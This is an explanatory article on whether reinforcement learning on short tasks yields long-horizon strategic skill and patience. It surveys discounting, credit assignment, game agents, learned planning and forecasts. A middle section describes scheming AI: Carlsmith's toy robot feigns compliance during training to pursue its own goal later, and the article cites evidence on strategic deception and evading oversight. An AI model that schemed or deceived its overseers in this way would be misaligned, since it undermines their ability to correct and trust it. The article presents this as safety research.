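# Can narrowly trained reinforcement-learning systems learn human-level strategy, and does patience require it?

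## What are reinforcement learning, strategic competence and deferred gratification?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains AI systems by trial and reward. The system acts, a procedure scores the result, and a training algorithm makes actions that led to high scores more likely. RL has produced programs that play chess and Go far better than any person. Developers now also use it as a late stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Most of the tasks in this stage are fairly short and easy for a computer to grade.

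Strategic competence is skill at reaching distant goals in varied settings where other agents respond and may oppose one's efforts. Good generals and negotiators have it. Deferred gratification is giving up a smaller reward now for a larger one later, as people do when they save money. It is an open question whether reinforcement learning on short, gradable tasks can produce human-level strategic competence, and whether a system needs anything like human intelligence to be patient.

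### Rewards, returns and discounting

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, starts from a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent observes something and picks an action, the environment responds, and the agent observes again. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and learning means changing that policy. A reward is a single number assigned to what happens at a step. In chess, the natural scheme is +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for everything else, including capturing a queen.

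An episode is a series of actions over which training adds up reward, such as one game or one attempt at a maths problem. The environment then resets and another episode begins. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, uses a stricter definition. It defines an episode as the period beyond which a model can ignore the consequences of its actions without training actively penalising it. People often call a chess game an episode without checking whether it meets this definition.

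Training pushes up the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow an action. Later rewards usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, and multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay. If r is the reward at a given step, the return G from step t onwards is:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, while at γ = 1 later rewards count as much as immediate ones, which works if the episode is sure to end.

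Suppose a system can take 1 point now or wait ten steps and collect 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05, so waiting is slightly better. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is worth 3 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.32, so taking the point now is much better. The better choice changes at a discount factor of roughly 0.896. Two systems on either side of that threshold could be equally clever and differ only in the discount factor somebody chose for them.

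The discount factor can also be read as caution about interruption rather than impatience. Murphy points out that discounting by γ amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction will end at the next step. On this reading, a system with a discount factor of 0.9 treats the 3 points as having a 35% chance of ever arriving, and one with 0.8 treats them as having an 11% chance. Murphy's rule of thumb is that γ = 1 − 1/T suits an agent expected to last about T more steps. A factor of 0.9 therefore corresponds to ten steps and 0.8 to five, which fits the second agent's refusal to wait ten steps.

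Discounting also favours speed. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a prize of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Delay is counted in steps, which can be any length, so a discount factor alone is a poor measure of patience in calendar time. With steps of a tenth of a second, a discount factor of 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds; if each step were a business quarter, the horizon would be about five years.

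### A game program and a language model

AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, is the clearest example of a system that learned from scratch. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with the rules of a game and a neural network with random settings. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations, and the program picks moves for both sides. Each finished game receives a score of +1, 0 or −1 under the rules. The training algorithm then shifts the network's estimates for positions from that game towards the score, and its move probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured.

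After four hours of this training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program. The fully trained version did not lose once in a 100-game match, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each kind of game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. The learning method is general, but each program it produces is narrow. Murphy distinguishes generalising across situations within one environment from generalising across environments. A trained copy of AlphaZero does the first superbly, since almost every middlegame it meets is new to it, but it cannot do the second.

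Before applying RL to a language model, developers pretrain it to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes RL that rewards answers people prefer from RL that rewards answers a computer can verify. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, describes the second kind in RL terms. Each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action, and the situation is the text so far. The reward is 1 if the maths answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The formula also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself, so this kind of RL builds on what the model learned in pretraining.

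DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came close to a pure case. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its developers took a pretrained model and applied RL using only simple rules, which checked whether the answer matched, the code ran and the format was right. They avoided using a second neural network as judge because a model under heavy training may find ways to fool it. That risk is one reason so much RL is done on maths and code. The model reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished product, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company added example conversations, further training on a wider range of material, and a second round of RL for helpfulness and harmlessness.

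"Narrow" means different things for AlphaZero and for a language model. AlphaZero is narrow in both its training and its competence. A language model can be rewarded on a narrow set of tasks and still attempt a broad range of them, since its pretraining text probably includes military history, negotiation manuals and novels about con men. This makes evidence from language models harder to interpret. If one is a capable strategist, RL may have taught it strategy or drawn out an ability it already had.

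### What "long-term" runs together

People describe a task, a motive and a talent as "long-term", and the three can come apart.

Task horizon is the number of dependent steps that a task needs from start to finish. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, stresses that task horizon is a property of the task, not of any system attempting it, and distinguishes it from how much text a model can attend to at once and from whether a system remembers anything between sessions. (The similarly named "time horizon", from the evaluation group METR, does describe systems. It is the time humans take to do tasks that a system completes with a given probability.) Goal horizon is how far into the future the outcomes that steer a system's choices extend. Strategic competence is the skill defined at the start, and "varied settings" is an important part of that definition.

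A Go program of AlphaZero's type is superb at a long task, a game of about 200 moves, but its goal horizon stops at the final move because its training included nothing after that. It cannot plan a holiday, because its input is a board position, its output is a move, and it has no way to represent a flight or a hotel. The opposite combination, distant goals with little competence, is common among people. For example, a man may want above all that his great-grandchildren be rich but be unable to run a shop.

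Such a program can also appear patient without deferring gratification. It may give up twenty stones and win a hundred moves later, but its training rewarded only the result of the game, not stones, so there was never a smaller reward to refuse. The choice between 1 point and 3 points does involve deferred gratification in the strict sense, though it requires no strategy.

Strategic competence is too broad to test as a whole, but it has at least five parts that an experimenter could measure separately. The Go program has some of them within its game.

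One part of strategic competence is modelling opponents, or working out what others believe, want and will do next. A tester can ask a system to predict a rival's next bid and compare the prediction with the actual bid. The Go program predicts its opponent's moves as if the opponent played as it does. This works well against strong players but would fail against a negotiator with different aims.

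Strategic competence also includes planning under uncertainty. Both players in Go see the whole board, but few strategists outside board games have complete information. In the formal theory, an agent that cannot see everything should keep a probability for each way the world might be and update those probabilities with every observation. Murphy calls the exact calculation "wildly intractable", so any real system has to approximate it. To test this ability, an experimenter can hide some of the facts and measure how far performance falls.

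Strategic competence also includes revising plans that have gone wrong. Chen and colleagues treat recovery from failure as a separate stage from planning, with its own research literature. A simple test is to break a tool or have an ally defect halfway through a task and see what the system does.

Managing a reputation matters only when dealings repeat and others remember past behavior. The Go program has no reputation to manage, since each game starts from an empty board. Testing whether a system can manage its reputation requires a series of trades with partners who can remember being cheated.

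The last part is judging one's own chances of success. If a system estimates a 70% chance of success on each of a hundred tasks, it should succeed at around seventy of them. The Go program estimates its chance of winning at every position, but it can do this only for Go. This skill deserves separate attention because it affects when a system acts. A system could be good at long tasks and have goals that extend far beyond them, and still act too early because it overestimates its chances.

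### Skill, patience and danger

The question in the title has three parts. The first is whether training that rewards success on short, checkable tasks can produce the five abilities above at a human level and outside those tasks. The second is whether patience, meaning holding out for a larger reward, requires general intelligence or something much simpler. The third is what harm a system could do if it had some of these traits but lacked others, for instance superb planning with no goals beyond the current task, or distant goals with poor judgement about when to act.

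The danger part makes the other two urgent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. This could happen passively, as people hand over more and more decisions, which doesn't require a patient machine. It could also happen actively, if systems work against their overseers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both routes and, for the active one, distinguishes what a system is able to do from how often and why it does it.

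Some accounts of the active route depend on a system that behaves well until it can win. In a toy example that Carlsmith reproduces in *Scheming AIs*, a robot in training wants to go to place B, but its trainers reward it for going to place A. It goes to A as long as training could change its goal, and then it goes to B. Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it plays along like this to gain power later, and a reward-seeker if it only wants a high score on the current episode. The robot's plan requires a goal that outlasts the episode, a willingness to forgo B for now, and a correct belief about when training can no longer change its goal. A system outside a toy world would need more abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, among the relevant ones, reaching long-term goals despite obstacles, inferring what people believe, deceiving them and evading oversight. Experts disagree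 about which combination would suffice, and some think the scenario is implausible.

Direct evidence is thin so far. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies of eight relevant properties and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, though it remained unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts. The systems tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, more than a year behind the current frontier. Uuk and colleagues also point out that, for the most dangerous properties, a fully realistic experiment may be one that no responsible researcher could run. Testing newer models will not remove this difficulty,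 so much of the case for or against a patient, scheming system has to rest on evidence about its component abilities and how training produces them.

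## How can a reward for finishing a task teach a system to plan ahead?

A chess program may win on move 60 because of something it did on move 20. The only reward is the +1 at the end, so the training algorithm has to work out which earlier moves deserve credit for it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Two common methods address it, and neither requires telling the system what a plan is.

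### Passing credit back to earlier moves

One way is to learn an estimate, for every position, of the return that will follow from it. This estimate is the position's value. In the simplest version, the algorithm looks at each step the program takes and nudges the value of the old position towards the value of the new one, plus any reward collected on the way:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

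Here s is the old position, s′ the new one, r the reward, γ the discount factor, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the nudge.

Suppose a program always wins by passing through positions A, B and C in that order. All three values start at 0, α is 0.5 and there is no discounting. In the first game only C changes, rising to 0.5, because only C is next to the reward. In the second game B moves halfway towards C's 0.5, to 0.25, and C rises to 0.75. In the third game A reaches 0.125. The reward's effect spreads back one position per game. If A is the position just after a queen sacrifice, its positive value now favours making the sacrifice, even though the reward comes several moves later.

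AlphaZero moves every estimate directly towards the final score, so a single game is enough to update its estimates for the opening. This is faster but noisier, because a later blunder that loses the game also lowers the estimate for a good early move.

The other way adjusts the policy directly and doesn't need value estimates. A popular version for language models is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage, which is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group average. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in an attempt. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about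 −0.58. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely, including any mistakes, and every token in the failed attempts less likely, even those that were part of a good idea.

Making every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely favors good moves on average. Suppose a program sacrifices its queen half the time in some position, and wins 60% of games when it does and 40% when it doesn't. Out of 100 sacrifices, 60 get a push up and 40 get an equal push down, so the sacrifice gains 20 pushes overall. Over 100 games in which the program keeps its queen, that choice loses 20. Only the result of the game counts, so losing the queen carries no penalty of its own. A move that doesn't affect the result gets as many pushes up as down.

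The drawback of this method is noise. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this noise while training a small language model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. They compared actions the model took in identical situations across different attempts. At the worst point in training, over 40% of these actions were made more likely by one attempt and less likely by another. These opposing changes cancelled out, leaving less than a fifth of the signal.

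### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was the most ambitious early test of whether these methods could work in long games. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight for about 45 minutes. It acted about 20,000 times per game and could see only the part of the map near its team's units and buildings.

In an early account of the project, OpenAI (2018) described raising the discount factor during training from 0.998 to 0.9997. This increased the delay that halves a reward's weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. At 0.998, a victory 20,000 steps away has a weight of about 4 in a billion billion. At 0.9997, its weight is about 1 in 400, which is still enough to matter if the victory is worth a lot.

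A later training run produced the version that beat the world champions in April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) continued training a skilled agent from that project with different discount factors. They expressed each discount factor as a horizon in game time, about 1.4 times the half-life. The agent had previously trained with a three-minute horizon. Longer horizons made it win more often, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank. The final system used a 14-minute horizon.

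The training algorithm processed far less than 14 minutes of play at a time. The machines running the games sent off their data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), training traced errors back through the network's memory for only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. Most fragments ended long before the game did, so the value estimate at the end of each fragment had to stand in for the rest of the game, as in the relay from C to B to A.

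The system learned to sacrifice gold for control of the map. This was deferred gratification in the strict sense because gold earned a reward of its own, unlike the stones AlphaZero gave up. The system also repeatedly abandoned the safer side of its own territory to take the enemy's. A professional commentator told OpenAI that he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play. But Berner and colleagues noticed that the final agent was less patient with resources and slow-recharging abilities, using them more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity.

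However, OpenAI Five was rewarded for kills, gold and other signs of progress as well as for winning, and Berner and colleagues considered these extra rewards important to its success. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy, and limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes. In a simpler one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI tried rewarding only wins and losses. The agent still learned to play well, reaching the level of a semi-professional, but it learned about ten times more slowly and fell well short of the best version of the agent.

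### Looking for plans inside networks

A well-timed sacrifice is weak evidence of planning, because a network might only recognise the kind of position in which giving up a knight tends to work. AlphaZero's ability to look ahead is also unsurprising, because its designers wrote a search procedure for it. A more informative test is whether reward can produce look-ahead inside a network without one.

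The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network in these studies uses a model-free design from 2019, which means it has no search and no built-in simulator of the game. It solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested it was using the time to plan.

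Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the agent's network with linear probes, very simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the picture of the board. The predictions formed connected routes between boxes and targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

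A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one. On the short route they added the pattern of activity that means "never", and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the right direction. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar strength had these effects in 4% to 34% of levels. In snapshots from earlier in training, the routes became readable at about the time that the agent started to benefit from extra thinking time.

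In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the plan redirected a box as intended in 49% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the edit worked for any direction that did not obviously ruin the level. When they stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and switched to it.

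They also found that the agent sometimes paces in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, although it loses 0.1 points with each step. Its plans improved faster while it paced than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six penalty-free steps to think, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The extra time also made the agent less hasty. In levels that it solved only with those steps, it had been pushing the first box onto a target about four steps too soon. Although nobody rewarded the agent for waiting, training taught a network with 1.29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to accept a small penalty now for a better result later.

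Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. Bush and colleagues call it planning because the network forms routes, revises bad ones and acts on the result. Taufeeque and colleagues agree that the network has a plan but found little sign that it compares several plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence in that conclusion. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly traced the mechanism. Some channels in the network store future pushes, and the connections between them encode how each push changes a box's position, so the "model-free" network had learned part of a model of its world. The reward in the 2024 study was not purely for finishing, since the agent earned 1 point for each box on a target as well as 10 for completing the level.

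The chess evidence comes from a stronger player but is less clear-cut. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a program in the style of AlphaZero. They switched off its search and examined only the network that suggests moves. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's internal activity on a single square with that from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the destination square of White's second move, h4 in the example, reduced the network's confidence in the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. For squares with no special role, even the largest effect averaged only the equivalent of a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict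 White's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network failed, many of them involving sacrifices. They do not claim that Leela's network looks ahead in every position. It also learned partly by imitating the moves that its search favored, so some of its foresight may be a compressed copy of a search that people designed. The Sokoban network had no search to imitate. A network that can look ahead also may not always act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of a chess network, argues that learned priors override look-ahead.

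Together, these studies show that reward can produce something that deserves to be called a plan, at least within one game and over dozens of steps.

### Why longer tasks are harder

The system can learn this way only if it sometimes succeeds. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that success may become exponentially rare as tasks get longer. If every step carries some chance of leading to a dead end, and the only reward comes after the last step, each added step reduces the chance of getting any useful signal by a constant factor. This argument is part of their wider case against the idea that AI will take over through superior long-range planning.

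Suppose a task has 100 steps and each has a 10% chance of a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 37,600. With 200 steps, it is about 1 in 1.4 billion. A system trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because each attempt's reward equals the group average.

Fu and colleagues proved a version of this claim. They considered a task made of n subproblems, where the model solves each one with probability p if it has solved all the earlier ones. If the only reward comes at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update shrinks in proportion to p to the power n/2. In the example above, that ratio is on the order of 1 in 194. It grows only with the square root of the number of attempts averaged, so it takes around 194², or 37,600, attempts to raise it to about 1.

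The result is very sensitive to the chance of error, though. If the chance of hitting a dead end at each step falls from 10% to 1%, the system completes the 100-step task 37% of the time. A language model that has learned a lot from pretraining may start much closer to 1% than a network with random settings would. Its success rate would still fall exponentially as tasks get longer, but much more slowly.

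Barak and Edelman also explain why AlphaZero escaped the problem. Chess has few legal moves at each turn, and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which is impossible in most of life. Self-play also helps, because the program and its copy are equally bad at first, and a blunder loses only if the other side can exploit it. One side can therefore win long before either plays well.

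### Rewards along the way

The obvious remedy is to reward progress before the end. If the 100-step task is divided into ten segments of ten steps, each with its own reward, the system initially completes about 35% of the segments it starts. It begins to learn the first segment almost immediately, and reaches the second more often as it improves. Its initial chance of completing all ten is still 1 in 37,600, but it can now learn before it completes the whole task.

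Poorly designed partial rewards can teach a system to collect them without ever finishing the task. Fu and colleagues propose a method called progressive point matching that avoids this problem. It splits a reference solution to each problem into intermediate results and rewards the model whenever a segment of its work reaches more of them. If the model reaches the final answer by another route, it gets full credit for the results it skipped. As long as some policy can solve the task reliably, the best policy under these rewards is therefore also the best under the outcome reward.

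Fu and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Infinite, which generates maths problems with solutions of any chosen length. They gave a small language model the same amount of training with each kind of reward. The table gives its success rates.

| Length of solution | Before RL | Outcome reward only | Progressive point matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% | 41.5% |
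| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% | 19.1% |

The partial rewards made no useful difference on the shortest problems. They raised the success rate on medium-length problems from near zero to about 40%, and they helped on the longest problems but left most of them unsolved. On ordinary competition maths, the method scored slightly higher than plain GRPO on a held-out test set (45.9% against 44.1%) and slightly lower on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition (53.5% against 56.0%).

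A side result suggests that training can unintentionally teach a model to rush. On very hard problems, the model did better after training with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt than with a limit of 8,000. Fu and colleagues think the longer limit made success just possible, so the model learned to rush to a guess before it ran out of tokens. With the shorter limit it never succeeded, so all of its reward came from making progress.

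Wang and colleagues rewarded milestones that a program can detect, such as picking up an object or heating it. Under GRPO, around 40% of the model's attempts at ALFWorld tasks reached at least one milestone but then failed and received no reward. With milestone rewards, the share of attempts the model learned from rose from 24% to 82%. Success on long tasks, where the best solution takes more than seven steps, rose from 53.5% to 92.9%. Even these plans are very short by human standards.

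The method also assumes that how the agent reaches a milestone hardly matters once it gets there. That is reasonable for heating an egg but less so for a negotiation, where a signature obtained by lying looks the same as one obtained honestly until the other side finds out.

Another remedy is a curriculum, which starts with easier versions of a task. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) gave agents hints about what to do early on, then more detailed observations later in training. Success rates rose by an average of 2.82 percentage points, but some scores fell. On tasks where the user had left out essential information, one model's score dropped from 41% to 34%, perhaps because the hints had taught it to continue when it should have asked for that information.

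No method of assigning credit can reward something the system never tried. Rong, Shi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *SERO* and propose a workaround. They return the agent to a situation it reached itself, let an expert program continue from there, and train the agent on what the expert does.

These remedies all need outside help, whether a reference solution, a list of milestones, good hints, or an expert together with a world that researchers can rewind. People can supply that help for maths, code and household chores, but nobody can list in advance the milestones for a strategy that no person has thought of. Rewarding familiar signs of progress could even discourage the system from making a sacrifice that delays them all. Self-play is the main exception, because the opponent provides the curriculum, but it needs a game with clear rules and a clear winner.

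### When length alone is not the problem

Theorists have studied a cleaner version of the question: if a task gets longer and nothing else about it changes, how many more attempts does a learner need? Ruosong Wang, Simon Du and colleagues, in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), proved that the number need grow only with the logarithm of the length. Their algorithm was far too slow to run in practice. Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du removed that drawback in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2021). For a task with S possible situations and A possible actions, they showed that a learner's total shortfall over K attempts, compared with the best policy, is at most about

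√(SAK) + S²A

times some logarithmic factors. The length of the task appears only inside the logarithms. A long task is then barely harder than a single-step one with the same situations and actions.

These results seem to contradict Barak and Edelman because they concern a different kind of learner. If one action in ten is always fatal at each step of the 100-step task, a learner that acts at random and changes only after a reward will succeed about once in 37,600 attempts. A learner that recognises each situation, notices when it has made a fatal move and never repeats it can fail at most 100 times in total.

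The proofs rely on strong assumptions. There must be a fixed, finite list of situations, and the learner must always know which one it is in. The same action in the same situation must have the same chances of leading to each outcome, however late in the task it comes. The total reward for an attempt must not exceed 1, however long the attempt lasts. The learner must also deliberately try actions it knows little about, which GRPO does not do.

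Most of these assumptions fail in real strategic settings. A negotiator's situation includes everything both sides have said, so almost every situation is new and S grows very quickly as the talks go on. Opponents also adapt as they learn, so the same move may work once and fail the next time. A learner in such settings cannot list the fatal moves one at a time, so it has to recognise when a new situation resembles an old one and apply what it learned there.

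## Do skills learned on short or narrow tasks carry over to long and unfamiliar ones?

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that an AI system able to run a company would have to learn most of what it needs on other tasks and then generalise. It could not learn the job itself by trial and error, because that would take thousands of careers, each lasting years and putting a real company at risk.

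Ngo contrasted two approaches to building AI, which he saw as parts of a spectrum. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately, much as engineers have to design a separate device for each use of electricity. Programs that play Go or StarCraft were task-based. In the generalisation-based approach, a system draws on earlier experience to take on new tasks with little or no specific training. Ngo's example was GPT-2, an early language model that learned to predict the next word and then did well on other language tasks. People generalise too, using skills such as abstraction, which they gained from evolution and childhood, to do jobs that no ancestor ever did. Ngo was sceptical of Eric Drexler's argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the task-based approach would scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks.

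In Daniel Filan's 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo variously described general intelligence as coping with many environments, learning from few examples, and acting coherently for weeks or months. He thought these abilities were connected because a system can rely on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but such rules are not enough when tasks are long, varied or short of data. If so, a system that learns to handle longer tasks should also get better at unfamiliar ones. Later experiments support this only in part. Systems have become much better at long tasks, but these gains have carried over unevenly to new subjects.

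### How long do the training tasks have to be?

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Her formula was:

training computation = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of calculations the model does per second of its own experience, P is its number of parameters, and K and α are constants that determine how much more data a larger model needs. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether one version of a model is better than a slightly different one. It might be a second for predicting the next word, or it might be years for running a company.

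Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Three years contain about 95 million seconds, so the choice of H could multiply the compute needed for training by that much.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon started from how slowly AI systems learn. People reach a professional standard at StarCraft or Dota in a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 years of simulated play at StarCraft and OpenAI Five needed 7,000 at Dota. A system that learned a new job at that rate would be useless, so Cotra thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Developers might achieve this by training a system to be a good learner, as evolution did with animals. But evolution compared learners over generations lasting months or years, and training might need feedback at similar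 intervals.

She also gave reasons why much shorter training might be enough. People can immediately reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. A long decision often consists of short reasoning steps, so a system could learn the steps and string them together. Some skills, such as addition, work on problems of any length once learned.

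The long-range part of a task may also be simple. In Cotra's toy example, a simulated body earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Controlling the limbs is complicated, but the system can quickly find out whether a movement works. The reward for continuing left takes 10,000 steps to arrive, but the system has almost nothing to learn about that part of the task. If the long-range part makes up a thousandth of what the system has to learn, the average horizon is only about 11 steps. The example fits a strategist whose plan is to keep buying land much better than one who has to change plans whenever a rival responds.

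Two later discussions favour the lower-compute end of Cotra's range. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that running a company may have a horizon 100 million times longer than balancing a pole, but that developers could do most of the training on short tasks and add a small amount of long-task data. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that RL experiments implied lower computing needs than a simple reading of the formula suggests, though that result does not account for how rare rewards are in long tasks.

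John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was leading its post-training work when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in May 2024 for *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He expected any kind of training on long projects to make models a lot better at them, partly because developers had done so little of it. He said people probably use the same mental machinery to think about next month, next year and the next century. They don't need a discount factor for each timescale, because language can describe all of them. Models might therefore cross a threshold and suddenly cope with much longer tasks. But Schulman did not think that staying coherent over long tasks would be enough to make a model a human-level colleague. It might still lack taste, for example, or deal badly with ambiguity.

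His prediction that models would carry out whole coding projects within a year or two has held up well. By the time of *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. The review treats Cotra's shortest horizon as refuted because systems passed it without reaching human-level ability. It considers the longest unlikely because people can usually split a multi-year project into pieces that take less than a year.

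This comparison is loose, because Cotra's horizon describes training while METR's figures measure performance. The point about splitting projects is also weaker for strategy than for engineering. A new engineer can finish a bridge from the drawings, but a campaign against a rival is harder to hand over because much of it consists of hunches about what the rival will do next.

Cotra's overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten attributes this mainly to faster progress in training algorithms. Their efficiency roughly tripled each year, but Cotra had assumed annual growth of about 30%. The choice of horizon mattered less than she had feared, compared with an error that large compounding every year.

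### What a small gain in reliability buys

The simplest explanation for the growth in task length needs no new skill at all. If a model gets each step right with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task, H, that the model can complete with probability s:

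H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table applies the formula to an even chance of success and to a 99% chance.

| Success per step | Steps with a 50% chance of finishing | Steps with a 99% chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | less than 1 |
| 99% | about 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length, so steady doubling requires smaller and smaller gains in accuracy per step. Someone who saw only short tests could conclude that progress had stalled.

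The last column shows that, for a given model, requiring a 99% chance of success instead of a 50% chance makes the feasible task about 69 times shorter. Real data show a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* estimates that stricter reliability would shrink a one-hour time horizon more than tenfold. The 50% figure is a reasonable guide for a programmer who can discard a failed attempt, but a poor one for someone whose plan fails if a single lie is discovered.

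The formula assumes the error rate stays constant and the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens in practice with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure means the model could not carry out a plan it already had.

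All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself caused some of the decline. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They suggest that pretraining is responsible, because it teaches a model to continue a text in the same pattern. Unlike people, who usually get better at a repetitive job with practice, these models got worse after seeing their own mistakes, and making them larger did not fix the problem.

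Models trained to reason in writing before answering did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not do four additions in a single turn, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, did over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. All of these models are more than a year old. R1's developers had trained it heavily on maths and code problems, so its result is some evidence that practice on short problems helps with long ones. But part of the improvement must come from having room to write down the running total.

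Keeping a total is also the least strategic part of any long task, because someone else has supplied the plan and no opponent is trying to interfere.

### Training for length

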